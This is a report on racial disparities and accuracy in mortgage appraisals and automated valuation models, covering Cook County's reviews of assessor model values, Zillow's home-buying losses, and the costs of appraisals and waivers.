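A human reviewer could remove unfair differences in home values or introduce them. An appraiser may, knowingly or not, give the same house a lower value when its owner is Black. A model that has no data on the owner's race can't do this directly. But it may be less precise in mostly Black neighbourhoods, and its estimates may reflect prices that past discrimination lowered.

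Imprecision can harm owners even when the model isn't biased. Suppose a model's errors average zero everywhere, but have a standard deviation of 8% in one neighbourhood and 16% in another. If the errors follow a bell curve, the model undervalues 11% of homes in the first neighbourhood by more than 10%, and 27% in the second. Owners of undervalued homes can borrow less, and they gain nothing when the model overvalues their neighbours' homes.

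### Fannie Mae's refinancing study

*Appraising the Appraisal* (Williamson and Palim, 2022) compared 1.8 million refinancing appraisals from 2019 and 2020 with the estimates of two Fannie Mae models. One model chooses and adjusts comparables much as an appraiser does, and the other uses machine learning. The study looked at refinancing because the appraiser usually meets the owner, who often states their race on the application. It counted an appraisal as overvalued if it was at least 10% above the model's estimate, and as undervalued if at least 10% below.

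| Owner and neighbourhood | Appraisals | Median gap from comparables model | Median gap from machine-learning model | Overvalued | Undervalued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black owner, mostly white area | 55,479 | −0.58% | −0.39% | 10% | 12% |
| White owner, mostly white area | 1,653,792 | +0.42% | +0.65% | 16% | 12% |
| Black owner, mostly Black area | 34,193 | −0.25% | −0.63% | 13% | 14% |
| White owner, mostly Black area | 20,548 | +1.84% | +0.63% | 23% | 12% |

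The median gaps between Black and white owners are small, at about one percentage point in mostly white areas, or $4,000 on a $400,000 home. The difference is clearer in high appraisals, which white owners received more often. Low appraisals were about equally common for both groups. Receiving fewer high appraisals still puts Black owners at a disadvantage, because a high appraisal can get an owner more cash or a cheaper loan.

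Williamson and Palim warn that the research "is not an attempt to measure value accuracy, per se". They treat the models as neutral benchmarks and call the results indicative of possible bias but not conclusive. Gentrification could explain some of the gap. If white newcomers to a mostly Black area have renovated their homes, and the appraiser sees the new kitchens but the model has no data on them, the appraisals should be higher than the model's estimates.

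The models may also hide some bias, because Fannie Mae built them from past appraisals and they could reproduce any undervaluation of Black-owned homes in those appraisals.

Fannie Mae's appraisers reviewed more than 2,000 of the appraisals by hand. They often found that the original appraiser had drawn the neighbourhood's boundaries wrongly where values looked too high, and had described the home inaccurately where values looked too low. A second appraiser can find and correct such mistakes by checking the report against other records.

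### Why refinancing studies disagree

Pinto and Peter (2021), of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, concluded in *How Common Is Appraiser Racial Bias?* that racial bias in refinancing appraisals was uncommon and not systemic. One of their three tests compared appraised homes with homes that received appraisal waivers. In that test, appraisals lowered values by 0.8% for white owners and 1.4% for Black owners, according to *Racial Bias by Appraisers Is Uncommon & Not Systemic* (AppraisersBlogs). The other two tests also gave a difference of about 0.6 percentage points.

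That difference isn't far from Fannie Mae's, so the dispute is partly about how large a gap has to be before it counts as bias. The plausible range for Black owners ran from 3.2% lower to 0.3% higher, so the true difference between the groups could be anywhere from zero to more than two points. Loans that qualify for waivers also differ from loans that need appraisals, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

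The choice of benchmark can change the measured racial difference even when the loans are the same. *Do Appraiser and Borrower Race Affect Valuation?* (Ambrose, Conklin and colleagues, 2022) studied more than 220,000 refinancings by the subprime lender New Century between 2000 and 2007. An earlier abstract, reproduced in Public Citizen's *Study finds borrower race does not affect appraiser valuation*, reported no large, systematic differences. The 2022 version found that appraisals were 0.9 points lower, relative to a commercial model's estimates, for Black owners than for comparable white owners.

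Ambrose and colleagues then checked the model against purchase prices and found that it undervalued homes bought by Black buyers by about 2%. Correcting for this raised the appraisal gap for Black owners to 3.6 points. Suppose a home is worth $400,000, and the model estimates its value at $392,000 and the appraiser at $388,000. The appraisal is 3% below the home's true value but only about 1% below the model's estimate.

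The correction assumes purchase prices are a fair measure of value for every group. If Black buyers pay more than white buyers for similar homes, the model may have been right, and the correction would exaggerate appraisers' bias. The loans also come from a housing boom with loose lending rules, so the gap may differ in size today.

Hiring a more diverse group of appraisers might not close the racial gap in appraisals. In a later version of their study, *Do Appraiser and Borrower Race Affect Mortgage Collateral Valuation?*, Ambrose, Conklin and colleagues put the discount for Black owners at 4.2 points with white appraisers and 4.1 with Black appraisers. Similarly, Conklin, Coulson and colleagues (2026) found in *Appraisal and Gender* that the appraiser's gender mostly made no difference to values in the same period.

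The 2022 version found small discounts spread across many appraisers, which suggests that the gap isn't caused by a few very biased ones. However, 4% of appraisers valued Black owners' homes at least 30 points lower, relative to white owners' homes, than the benchmark implied. Some of these appraisers had few cases, so their extreme results could be due to chance.

### Two visits to the same house

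A paired test does not need a model. *Faulty Foundations* describes one by the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, an advocacy group, which had interracial couples show their home to two appraisers. The Black partner met one appraiser and the white partner met the other, and the couple changed the decor to match the partner who was present.

The white partners' appraisals were nearly $7,000 higher on average, according to American Banker's *Property comparisons are at heart of appraisal bias, advocacy groups claim*, but the Black partner received the higher value for some homes. NCRC also found that appraisers who met the Black partner were more likely to choose comparables in neighbourhoods with more Black residents.

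In this design, both appraisers see the same rooms, so they observe the home's condition directly. But two appraisers often disagree for reasons unrelated to race, as the paired appraisals of foreclosed homes showed, so researchers need to test many homes before they can conclude much from the average about appraisers in general.

### Purchases and neighbourhoods

Studies of purchases usually measure how often an appraisal falls below the contract price. A report cited in *Machine Learning Fairness in House Price Prediction* (2025) put the share at about 12.5% in Black communities, 15% in Hispanic ones and 7.4% in white ones. These studies mostly examine the neighbourhood's racial makeup, because the appraiser rarely meets the buyer.

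Findings on the buyer's own race are less consistent. Ambrose and colleagues found no systematic bias against minority buyers in New Century's purchase loans. *Mind the Appraisal Gap* (Jackson, 2024) matched appraisals from 2018 to 2020 with buyers' race. In areas where most residents were minorities, minority buyers were nearly twice as likely as white buyers to get a low appraisal. Elsewhere, Black and Hispanic buyers were less likely to get one than white buyers of similar homes. Jackson cautions that the differences do not prove discrimination, since appraisers may know some neighbourhoods less well.

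Grodzicki, Cannon and colleagues (2024), in *Home Purchase Appraisals in Minority Neighborhoods*, found evidence for that explanation in appraisals from 2015 to 2019. Low appraisals were 66% more common in a neighbourhood where half the residents were Black than in one with no Black residents. They were still at least 23% more common after allowing for the home, the comparables, the neighbourhood and the individual appraiser.

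Grodzicki and colleagues also used a neighbourhood's racial makeup in 1970 to separate race from recent changes in the neighbourhood, and the estimate fell to 13%. The effect largely disappeared when the appraiser had worked in the neighbourhood before, or when other appraisers had recently valued many homes there, but general experience didn't reduce it. A lender might therefore reduce the gap by choosing appraisers who know the area.

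Another cause, which is easier to correct, is that appraisers often fail to adjust older comparable sales for rising prices. In *Underappraisal Disparities and Time Adjustments to Comparable Sales Prices in Mortgage Appraisals*, Doerner and Susin (2024) found that appraisers made this adjustment for only around 10% of properties, and less often in Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods. The missing adjustments accounted for as much as 67% of the gap in low appraisals for Black neighbourhoods and 49% for Hispanic ones.

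Suppose a comparable sold for $300,000 nine months ago and prices have since risen 6%. The adjusted price is $318,000, which is enough to support a contract price of $315,000. Without the adjustment, the appraisal may fall $15,000 short. Software can apply a local price index to every comparable, so a model could correct an appraiser's failure to adjust.

The Appraisal Institute rejects the study in *Time Adjustment Research Contains Multiple Flaws* (2024), accusing it of misrepresenting the appraisal process and demonising the profession. One reason for caution is that the contract price isn't necessarily the market value. Doerner and Susin found that appraisers mainly record time adjustments when the appraisal would otherwise fall below the contract price. If appraisers everywhere raise their valuations to reach the contract price but do so less often in Black neighbourhoods, the low appraisals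 there could be closer to market value and still be unfair.

Sellers and buyers may also see a low appraisal differently. Williamson and Palim cite research finding that more than half of purchases with a low appraisal were renegotiated, often in the buyer's favour. But Jackson found that a low appraisal more than doubles the chance that the lender rejects the loan. Jackson also found that lenders are more likely to reject Black and Hispanic applicants than white applicants after a low appraisal.

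Freddie Mac concluded that possible overpayment by minority buyers and differences in comparables explained only a modest part of the gap. Overpayment could contribute because an accurate appraisal would fall below an inflated price.

### Larger model errors in Black neighbourhoods

Zhu, Neal and Young (2024), in *Racial Disparities in Automated Valuation Models*, tested an unnamed vendor's model on about 62,600 home sales in the Atlanta and Memphis areas in 2018. The model's mean absolute percentage error was 36.3% in majority-Black neighbourhoods and 13.8% in majority-white ones. It didn't systematically undervalue homes in Black neighbourhoods.

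Much of the difference comes from price levels. The average home was worth about $128,000 in the Black neighbourhoods and $329,000 in the white ones, so a $20,000 error would be 16% of the first value and 6% of the second. In dollars, the model's errors were usually smaller in Black neighbourhoods. But percentages matter more to a lender setting a loan-to-value ratio and to an owner whose home is most of their wealth.

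The 36.3% mean also reflects some very large errors, since the standard deviation in Black neighbourhoods was 58 points.

Zhu and colleagues then estimated how much of the gap remained as they took more features into account:

| Features taken into account | Remaining gap in mean error |
|---|---|
| County | 21.0 points |
| Also the home's value | 4.8 points |
| Also the variety of home ages and values nearby | 4.0 points |
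| Also local income, gentrification and sales activity | 3.6 points |
| Also the home's exterior condition | 3.5 points |

The condition ratings came from software that examined aerial photographs of roofs, yards and driveways. Errors were 4.4 points larger for homes in poor condition than for similar homes in good condition. But accounting for condition barely reduced the racial gap, partly because poor ratings were not much more common in Black neighbourhoods, at 46% of homes compared with 34%. Aerial photographs don't show the inside of a home, so the study doesn't rule out a larger role for interior condition.

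The study also used machine learning, but only to predict the vendor model's errors. Boosted trees predicted the errors more accurately than regression. When the researchers changed the neighbourhood label from Black to white and kept everything else the same, the predicted error fell from 36.2% to 31.2%. They call the five-point difference an upper bound and suggest that historic racism could be a key factor. The test can't separate the effect of historic racism from the effects of other features missing from the data.

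Zhu and colleagues cite Fannie Mae's study as a sign that models may be more accurate than appraisers for refinancing. But that study used models as its benchmark, so it can't show whether the models or the appraisers were closer to market value.

Other models may do better. The vendor Veros reported no evidence of racial bias in its own model after looking for a link between a neighbourhood's racial makeup and the number of homes misvalued by more than 15% (GlobeSt, *Veros Claims No Evidence of Racial Bias in Its AVM*, 2022). A lender should run the same test on its own sample of sales before relying on a vendor's result. National Mortgage News' *Two reports present very different pictures of appraisal bias* suggests that the choice of model and location could explain why studies of models disagree.

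Recent independent research suggests that valuation models can be made fairer with little loss of accuracy. *Machine Learning Fairness in House Price Prediction* adjusted the training of a boosted-tree model to treat racial and ethnic groups more evenly. One measure of unfairness fell from 0.28 to 0.10, while the model's overall error hardly changed. Adjusting for race alone achieved much less. In property taxation, Smith and colleagues found that more accurate models could also narrow racial gaps between neighbourhoods at little or no cost. They consider the gaps that remain within similar neighbourhoods harder to fix, partly because US law restricts the use of race in governments' models.

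### What a reviewer could correct

None of these studies looked at appraisers changing a model's estimate, so they give only indirect evidence about human review. A visit to the home should help most where the model is least precise, but having few sales to compare makes valuation harder for appraisers too, and they may not know the neighbourhood.

Sending every estimate with a low confidence score to an appraiser would probably mean that appraisers value more homes in Black neighbourhoods. The owners might get more precise values, but would also be more exposed to any bias in appraisers' judgement. The US rule's nondiscrimination requirement gives lenders a reason to check the results of this routing as well as the model's estimates.

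A second appraiser is a weak check on a bias that many appraisers share. Fannie Mae's study recommends desktop and hybrid appraisals, which reduce contact between owners and appraisers. These could help if meeting the owner causes the bias, but the appraiser would still know the neighbourhood, and whoever inspects the home could still describe it unfairly.

Lenders can look for racial bias by comparing appraisals with model estimates across many loans. If the two typically differ by 13%, a gap of four percentage points between racial groups can't be seen on a single home, but a lender with about 170 comparable appraisals in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting it. The lender would still need later sale prices to tell whether the appraisers or the model caused the gap.

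Neither a reviewer nor a better model can correct prices that discrimination has depressed. Brown and Engler point out that even a perfectly accurate model may perpetuate the effects of redlining, the past practice of denying loans in Black neighbourhoods. Suppose a house sells for $300,000 in a mostly Black area but would sell for $400,000 in a similar white area. An accurate appraiser and an accurate model would both value it at $300,000. If a reviewer raised the value to $400,000, an 80% loan would be $320,000, which is $20,000 more than the lender could recover by selling the house.

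A reviewer can correct an appraisal that draws its comparables from too narrow an area. If buyers also consider homes across a neighbourhood boundary, sales there are evidence of market value, and an appraiser makes a mistake by leaving them out because of the residents' race.

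## Organisations whose staff changed the model's values

Lenders publish little about what happens when their staff change a model's values, but there is more evidence from two organisations outside mortgage lending. In Illinois, the Cook County Assessor's staff changed most of a model's values before using them for property tax, and outside analysts measured the effect. Zillow, the property website, used a model to buy homes, and reporters pieced together how its managers relaxed the checks on the model's offers.

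### Hand review in Cook County

The Cook County Assessor's Office estimates the market value of every home in Chicago and its suburbs and revalues a third of the county each year. Owners share the tax bill in proportion to their assessed values, which should be 10% of market value. From 2009 to 2017, the office used a separate linear regression for each township. Staff then went through and adjusted the results, a step called hand review.

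After a Chicago Tribune investigation in 2017 suggested that the system harmed poorer homeowners, the assessor, Joseph Berrios, and the president of the county board asked Civic Consulting Alliance, a non-profit consultancy, to examine it. *Residential Property Assessment in Cook County* (2018) followed about a million homes through the 2014 to 2016 valuations and compared the values after each step with sale prices, using 22,653 sales.

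The study measured scatter with the coefficient of dispersion. For each sold home, the analyst divides the assessed value by the sale price. The coefficient is the average percentage gap between these ratios and their median, and it should be no more than 15. A second measure, price-related bias, is the change in the ratio when a home's value doubles. A bias of −0.24 means the owner of a $600,000 home pays tax at a rate 24% lower than the owner of a $300,000 home. The acceptable range is −0.05 to 0.05.

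| Values after | Scatter, county | Scatter, Chicago | Bias, county | Bias, Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 25 | 38 | −0.18 | −0.36 |
| Hand review | 15.1 | 24 | −0.11 | −0.21 |
| Appeals to the assessor | 14.6 | 24 | −0.12 | −0.22 |
| Appeals to the Board of Review | 15.4 | 25 | −0.13 | −0.24 |

Hand review looks successful in this table. Hand review and the other adjustments that the study counts in the same step changed 92% of the model's values and moved 46% of them by at least 10%.

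Some of the improvement was probably real, because the model had made large mistakes across whole townships. In Berwyn, it valued the typical home about 80% above its sale price, and staff lowered nearly every value by more than 20%. In Lakeview, on Chicago's North Side, it valued the typical home about 24% too low, and staff raised 85% of the values. Corrections like these make valuations more accurate for unsold homes as well as sold ones. But staff hardly need to look at each home to make them, since dividing every Berwyn value by 1.8 would have fixed the average error.

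### How selective reappraisal hides errors

The study also concluded that staff had probably treated sold homes differently from unsold ones, which assessors call selective reappraisal. Suppose the model values two identical homes at $200,000, and one of them sells for $250,000. A reviewer who sees the price raises that home's value to match but leaves the unsold home at $200,000.

| | Sold home | Unsold home |
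|---|---|---|
| Model's value | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Value after review | $250,000 | $200,000 |
| Market value | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Error after review | None | −20% |

The model valued both homes 20% too low, and the review corrected only the one that sold. A test against sale prices can include only that home, so it shows no error. The review also made the tax less fair, because the two owners would have paid the same and now one pays 20% less than the other.

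The sales in the study covered about 2% of the county's homes. If staff had moved each of those homes to its sale price and changed nothing else, the measured scatter would have fallen from 25 to zero, but the valuations of the other 98% would have been no better than before.

The study looked for selective reappraisal by comparing the changes to sold and unsold homes, which should be similar if staff treat both alike. Staff raised the values of 52% of sold homes but only 30% of unsold ones. By the study's criteria, 4 of the 38 townships looked suspicious after the model ran and 16 after hand review. Scatter fell 71% more in the newly suspicious townships than in the others.

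Part of this could have a more innocent explanation. Owners often paint or renovate before they sell, so sold homes may deserve higher values than their records suggest. Scatter also fell in the townships that weren't suspicious, which suggests some real improvement. The study couldn't separate real gains from false ones, partly because the office kept no history of each home's features at the time of sale or assessment, and 42% of the sales had no full date.

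### The office's reply and the new rules

Berrios replied that the problems went back 40 years and promised to carry out all the study's solutions, according to The Lansing Journal's *Cook County Assessor’s Office releases Civic Consulting Alliance study* (2018). That account doesn't mention selective reappraisal. Critics had reason to doubt the promise, since the Tribune articles quoted by Capitol Fax (2017) say that Berrios had earlier announced a more accurate model without using it. The office accused the Tribune of making false statements.

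In August 2018, Berrios announced an improved model for Chicago and said its results met or exceeded industry standards, as Citizen Newspaper Group's *Assessor’s Office releases improved residential assessment model used for 2018 Triennial Reassessment* reports. The assessor's office now lists the code for that year's model as unavailable because a vendor supplied the values.

Fritz Kaegi won the 2018 election for assessor and asked the assessors' association, IAAO, for an audit. *Practices and Procedures Audit of the Cook County, Illinois Assessor’s Office* (2019) found that the office had about a quarter of the staff it needed and showed no sign of regular inspections. Its 11 residential field staff could visit about 51,700 homes a year, so a full round would take 31 years. Hand review changed about 945,000 values in three years, so it can't have relied much on visits unless staffing had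 been far higher a few years before. The auditors called for written valuation guidelines.

The office has since published its model's code. It has used boosted trees for the whole county since 2021, training them on about 400,000 sales from nine years. It tests the model on the most recent 10% of sales, which it keeps out of training, and permanently saves the output of every run. Outsiders can therefore judge the model separately from any changes staff later make to its values.

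Before producing the final values, the office retrains the model on all the sales, including those it used for the test. This gives the model newer data, but the model has then learned from the price of every recently sold home, so its values for those homes will tend to fit better than its values for their unsold neighbours. Software can therefore cause a mild form of the same problem without any reviewer.

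Staff still review the model's values, under stricter rules. The Cook County Assessor's Office's *Desk Review*, an undated policy, tells analysts to look for values that are far from a recent sale price, have changed sharply since last year or don't fit with the values of similar homes nearby. The analyst then checks whether the sale was at arm's length, compares the home's recorded features with aerial and other photographs, and looks for errors in old records.

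If a recorded feature is wrong, the analyst corrects it and a senior data scientist recalculates the value with the model. The analyst doesn't choose the new value. A gap between the model's value and the sale price doesn't by itself justify a change, and every change needs a written comment. Under these rules, the home that sold for $250,000 would stay valued at $200,000 unless the analyst found an error such as an unrecorded extension.

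The policy doesn't remove the bias completely. Only sold homes have a recent price that can trigger a check, so an analyst may find an extension on a sold home and miss an identical one on the unsold home next door. Checking a random sample of unsold homes would show how often this happens. The assessor and several senior officials can also authorise a change without having to meet any stated test.

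These rules also leave reviewers little room to use the knowledge that makes human review useful. The model doesn't use a home's condition, because the records give over 98% of homes the same condition rating, and staff can't see inside. An analyst who learned that an interior was ruined would have no condition variable to correct and would need a senior colleague to step in.

### What changed after 2018

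Christopher Berry, a professor at the University of Chicago, has studied the county's assessments under both assessors. He estimated that unequal assessments had shifted $2.2 billion of tax in Chicago from undertaxed to overtaxed homes between 2011 and 2015, as quoted by Capitol Fax (2018). In 2025, he found that Kaegi had clearly made assessments fairer and brought them within industry standards for fairness, according to The Real Deal's *Kaegi credited with fixes to unfair tax system, but accuracy lags* (2025). The Cook County Assessor's Office, an interested party, says in its press release *Cook County Homeowners Saved $1.9 Billion Under Fritz Kaegi’s Reforms* (2025) that every group of homes is now taxed within 10% of its correct share.

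Berry also found that homes had become more undervalued overall. Assessed values averaged 8.2% of sale prices in Kaegi's second term, compared with 8.8% under Berrios and a target of 10%. At 8.2%, a $300,000 home is taxed as if it were worth $246,000. If every home is undervalued equally, homeowners still divide their part of the tax bill fairly. But a lender that undervalued every home by 18% would turn away many sound loans, so valuations that meet a tax assessor's standards may not meet a lender's.

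Civic Consulting Alliance had put the same ratio at 10.0% for 2014 to 2016. Selective reappraisal could explain some of the gap between that figure and Berry's 8.8%, if staff had raised the valuations of the sold homes in the test to match their sale prices and left other homes' valuations lower. But the studies cover different years and kinds of property, so this is only a possibility.

Hand review changed at the same time as the model, the data and the management, so Berry's results can't show how much the new review rules contributed. The best early result, in the northern suburbs, is also less impressive than it looks, because the old values there had already come close to passing the association's three tests, with scatter of 11 and a bias of −0.06 after hand review. The Cook County Assessor's Office's *New Study Shows 2019 Cook County Property Tax Assessments Met Standards* (2021) reports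 that the new values passed all three.

### What appeals did to the values

Owners can ask the assessor to reconsider a value, then appeal to the Board of Review, which has three elected commissioners. Berrios's office encouraged this, and its website called appeals "an important step in the valuation process", according to Illinois Policy's *Cook County property tax assessment process unfair to poorer homeowners*. Between 2014 and 2016, owners of 20% to 30% of homes appealed, more than 20 times the rate in the study's comparison areas.

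Appeals almost never raised a value. The assessor lowered 14% of values on appeal and raised 0.01%. Because hand review had left values slightly too high on average, these cuts brought the county's average closer to the target, but they also made the tax more regressive:

| Home's value | Lowered by the assessor | Lowered by the Board of Review |
|---|---|---|
| Under $200,000 | 6% | 7% |
| $200,000 to $500,000 | 19% | 18% |
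| Over $500,000 | 34% | 40% |

Owners of expensive homes were no more likely to win an appeal than other owners, but they appealed much more often. So the reviewers may have made the overall result less fair even if they treated each case fairly. According to the Tribune, homes in wealthier areas were already more likely to be undervalued. Civic Consulting Alliance recommended that appeals to the assessor focus on correcting factual errors.

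Under Kaegi, the argument moved to commercial property. The Cook County Treasurer's Office found that businesses received nearly 90% of the reductions in assessed value from appeals for 2021 to 2023. These reductions moved much of their tax onto homes. Kaegi's office blamed the Board of Review for undoing its work. The Cook County Board of Review (2026) says it uses evidence to correct overassessments, and that it ruled on 578,057 properties for the 2024 tax year. The Cook County Assessor's Office reports in *North Suburban Homeowners See Slower Burden Shift in 2025 Reassessment* that the board's decisions cut commercial values in the northern suburbs by 14% in 2025, compared with 20% in 2022.

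These practices may change again. Pat Hynes, who defeated Kaegi in the March 2026 primary, won the general election in November. *Cook County assessor favorite Patrick Hynes vows ‘stability,’ detente with appeals board* (Quig, 2026) reports that Hynes wants a better relationship with the board.

### What Zillow reported about its losses

In 2018, Zillow began buying homes, making light repairs and reselling them, so it had to predict prices three to six months ahead. On its earnings call, Zillow (2021) told investors that it had aimed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even, which is $8,000 on a $400,000 home.

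It missed that target badly in the third quarter of 2021, when it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). In its quarterly results, Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had bought them for more than it expected to sell them for. It expected another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the next quarter. Inman (2021) reports that the home-buying division lost $422 million in the third quarter. On 2 November, Zillow announced that it would close the business and cut a quarter of its workforce.

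Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices. In a letter to shareholders quoted by ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, the company said its forecasts had been too high and too low by much more than it had thought possible. A few weeks earlier, it had blamed a pause in buying homes on shortages of workers and supplies.

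### What staff said about the checks

Most of what we know about Zillow's human checks comes from news reports. Bloomberg Businessweek, citing current and former employees, competitors and business partners, reports that local estate agents originally set a price for each home, and that Zillow compared this price with the model's figure. A team of property experts in Seattle then vetted the offer. Zillow later cut back both checks to make offers faster and reduce costs. The article doesn't report how many offers people still reviewed or how often they changed one.

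In early 2021, prices rose faster than the model had predicted, so Zillow's offers were too low to attract enough sellers. One unnamed person told Bloomberg Businessweek that the company "turned up the dials" in the second quarter. *What Went Wrong With Zillow?*, a Wall Street Journal article, reports unnamed people saying that Zillow planned to offer well above the values chosen by its algorithm and its analysts (Parker and Putzier, 2021, quoted in Views by the Bay, 2021). If so, the company still had human opinions of value and decided to pay more.

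Anonymous employees told Business Insider that Zillow was trying to catch up with its rival Opendoor. One of them, quoted by Inman (2021), said that 74% of owners who asked for an offer were selling to Zillow, although executives wanted 50% to 60%. "No one pumped the brakes," the employee said. If the figure is right, Zillow had a warning that its offers were too generous well before it resold the homes.

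Mind Matters (2021), an opinion site, puts more weight on sellers' knowledge of their own homes. Suppose two homes are each worth $300,000, and Zillow offers $285,000 for one and $315,000 for the other. The first owner refuses and the second accepts. The offers are right on average, but Zillow overpays by 5% on the only home it buys. An agent's visit could reduce such losses by finding faults the owner knows about. But this problem existed from the start, so it can't fully explain why Zillow's losses jumped in late 2021.

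The accounts don't show that more human checks would have saved the business. Nobody has published a comparison of the homes people checked and the homes they didn't. Agents might have missed the turn in prices too, as appraisers of commercial property did in 2008. Redfin, a competitor that also bought homes, started making more cautious offers in March 2021, so more careful pricing was possible whether or not agents checked each home.

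### Lessons for a lender's override rules

Cook County's changes followed sale prices that reviewers could see, and Zillow's followed managers' goal of buying more homes. Neither influence had much to do with valuing the next home accurately. A mortgage lender's staff face a similar temptation when they know the contract price, and overrides that match it will look accurate in the same misleading way.

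A lender can look for this with a version of the county's test that compares overrides on purchases with overrides on refinancings, which have no contract price. If staff raise half of the model's values on purchases but only a quarter on refinancings, the lender should look at individual files to find out why. The gap alone would not prove bias, because the two groups of homes may differ.

Cook County's rule is that reviewers correct facts and the model recalculates the value. This would suit many lenders, because someone else can check a factual correction, for example to a floor area. The rule needs an exception for faults the model can't price, where a lender could let an appraiser set the value, with photographs and a written reason.

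Zillow's experience is a reason to record estimates of value separately from business decisions. If a model values a home at $400,000 and managers decide to offer $420,000, the file should show both figures and who approved the extra 5%. Otherwise, nobody can later tell a bad estimate from a deliberate overpayment. A lender also needs to record the date of each override and whether the reviewer knew a price, so that it can judge reviewers only on homes where they didn't know one.

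A lender cannot learn from either case whether an appraiser would improve its own model's values. The county's old model was poor, and the county's reviewers could rarely see a home, let alone its interior. Zillow needed to predict a home's price months ahead, and it lost money as soon as that price fell below its costs. In autumn 2021, KeyBanc analysts found that two-thirds of the Zillow listings they examined were priced below what the company had paid, by 4.5% on average. By contrast, if a lender had made an 80% loan on a home that then lost 4.5% of its value, the loan would still be only 84% of the home's value.

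## What review costs and what happens when it is waived

Borrowers normally pay for the appraisal, although the lender orders it and relies on it. A waiver saves the borrower a fee and some time. These savings are much easier to measure than the losses, because nobody learns what an appraiser would have found.

### Fees and waiting times

A traditional appraisal of a one-unit home costs about $500 to $550 in the old report format. The lower figure comes from a 2023 National Association of Realtors survey cited in *Lowering Credit Risk* (Karamon and McManus, 2024), and the higher one from Fannie Mae. The lender Better says in its *Appraisal waiver guide* that an appraisal takes a week or two. Freddie Mac projected that a waiver would let a loan close seven to ten days sooner and save the borrower $300 to $700, according to the FHFA Office of Inspector General's *An Overview of Enterprise Appraisal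 Waivers* (2018).

Desktop and hybrid appraisals should take less of the appraiser's time, but reliable figures for their fees and turn times are hard to find. Fannie Mae promotes both as efficient but gives no price for either. FHFA supported desktop appraisals partly to lower borrowers' costs, but its inspector general's audit, *FHFA Did Not Document Reviews of Desktop Appraisal Reports* (2023), found that the agency had not properly documented its reviews of them.

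In Sexton's *How tech is helping appraisals keep pace with a shrinking workforce* (2026), Tanya Wright, an executive at Class Valuation, explains the possible savings when an appraiser doesn't visit the house. In her example, an appraiser drives for an hour, then spends another hour measuring and photographing the house before writing the report. If the writing also takes an hour, an appraiser who skips the visit could value three times as many homes. In a hybrid appraisal, though, a data collector makes the visit, and someone still has to pay for that. Class Valuation sells hybrid appraisals, so it benefits if lenders expect large savings.

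### Fannie Mae's savings estimate

Fannie Mae estimates that its waivers, with and without property data, saved borrowers $3 billion on 5.34 million loans between January 2018 and June 2026. The figure is rounded up from $2.9 billion and assumes an average saving of about $550 per loan. Fannie Mae uses the estimate to promote waivers to lenders, so it has an interest in a large figure.

Appraisers lose the fees that borrowers save, and in *Putting Fannie Mae's $3 Billion Appraisal Savings Estimate in Context* (2026), the Appraisal Institute disputes Fannie Mae's figure. It notes that borrowers may still pay for property data, and that Fannie Mae doesn't disclose how many did or whether it deducted the cost. The objection is fair, but the effect is probably small. If one loan in ten needed an inspection at a hypothetical price of $200, the estimated savings would fall by about $107 million,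 or 4%.

The Appraisal Institute also notes that waivers have mostly gone to refinancings, where the main benefit to the borrower is usually a lower interest rate. The appraisal fee still matters for small loans. The Roosevelt Institute's *Unlocking the Significant Potential of Mortgage Refinancing* (2026) explains that closing costs generally don't vary with loan size, so they burden borrowers with small balances most, and these borrowers tend to have lower incomes. If refinancing cuts a borrower's payment by $50 a month, a $550 appraisal takes 11 months to recoup.

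### The new report format

The new appraisal format requires more details about each home, so appraisers spend longer on site. In *Appraisal changes raise key questions for brokers, NAMB president says* (2026), Michael Farrell, president of the National Association of Mortgage Brokers, says an appraisal management company recently quoted $555 for an appraisal in the old format and $850 in the new one. He expects the new format to add $200 to $300 to the price and three to five days to the wait, and he expects consumers to pay the increase. One quote doesn't establish a national price, and brokers have an interest in cheap, fast appraisals.

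Farrell blames the higher price on a shortage of appraisers ready to use the format. Clarksville Homebuyer Guide's *Half of Appraisers Say They’re UAD 3.6 Ready* (2026), a mortgage blog post, describes an August survey of 863 appraisers that supports this explanation. About half said they were ready, but only 29% of those planning to use the format had completed even one report. The extra cost may therefore shrink as appraisers gain experience, unless many of them leave.

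Lenders that weren't ready by 2 November 2026 could ask Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac for an exception. Mortgage Professional's *UAD 3.6 is here* (2026) explains that lenders with an exception may submit new reports in the old format until 19 May 2027, but that loans with old-format reports lose relief on value from 1 March. Before March, these lenders can offer borrowers a cheaper and faster appraisal without giving up that relief. Farrell worries that the extra months will encourage appraisers to put off learning the new format.

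### A shrinking workforce

The number of licensed and certified appraisers fell by more than 20% between 2007 and 2017, according to the inspector general, with the worst shortages in rural areas. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports that North Dakota asked in 2018 for temporary relief from the federal rules on appraisers' credentials because a shortage was delaying appraisals.

The new format may speed up retirements. Farrell says two professional bodies expect 23% to 25% of appraisers who visit homes to leave the field rather than adopt the format, and puts these appraisers' average age at over 62. Wright has heard appraisers say, "I'm not learning the new way, I'm out," though some of them may change their minds.

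Demand for appraisals is also low. Working RE's *2026 Market Update* describes appraisal volume in 2025 as flat and well below 2020 and 2021 levels, because high mortgage rates have discouraged refinancing. There may be enough appraisers for this volume but too few if rates fall and owners rush to refinance.

### How lenders use waivers

Higher appraisal fees and longer delays make waivers more attractive to lenders, which used to turn down most waiver offers. In March 2018 they accepted only about 7% of Fannie Mae's offers, according to the inspector general, and an FHFA official said that some borrowers preferred a full appraisal. McNamara reports that some lenders now use waivers partly to avoid a repeat of the high fees and delays of 2022.

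The American Enterprise Institute's data, as summarised by the Appraisal Institute, show that waivers were most common in refinancings without cash out:

| Loans in March 2026 | Share with a waiver |
|---|---|
| All Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans | 28% |
| Fannie Mae refinancings without cash out | 48% |
| Freddie Mac refinancings without cash out | 52% |
| Fannie Mae purchases at 80% to 90% of value | 9% |

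The overall share had peaked at nearly 50% in 2021. The 9% for purchases with small deposits was up from about 2% a year earlier, after Fannie Mae made such purchases eligible for waivers. All these figures predate the November deadline, so they can't show how many lenders are using waivers to avoid the new format.

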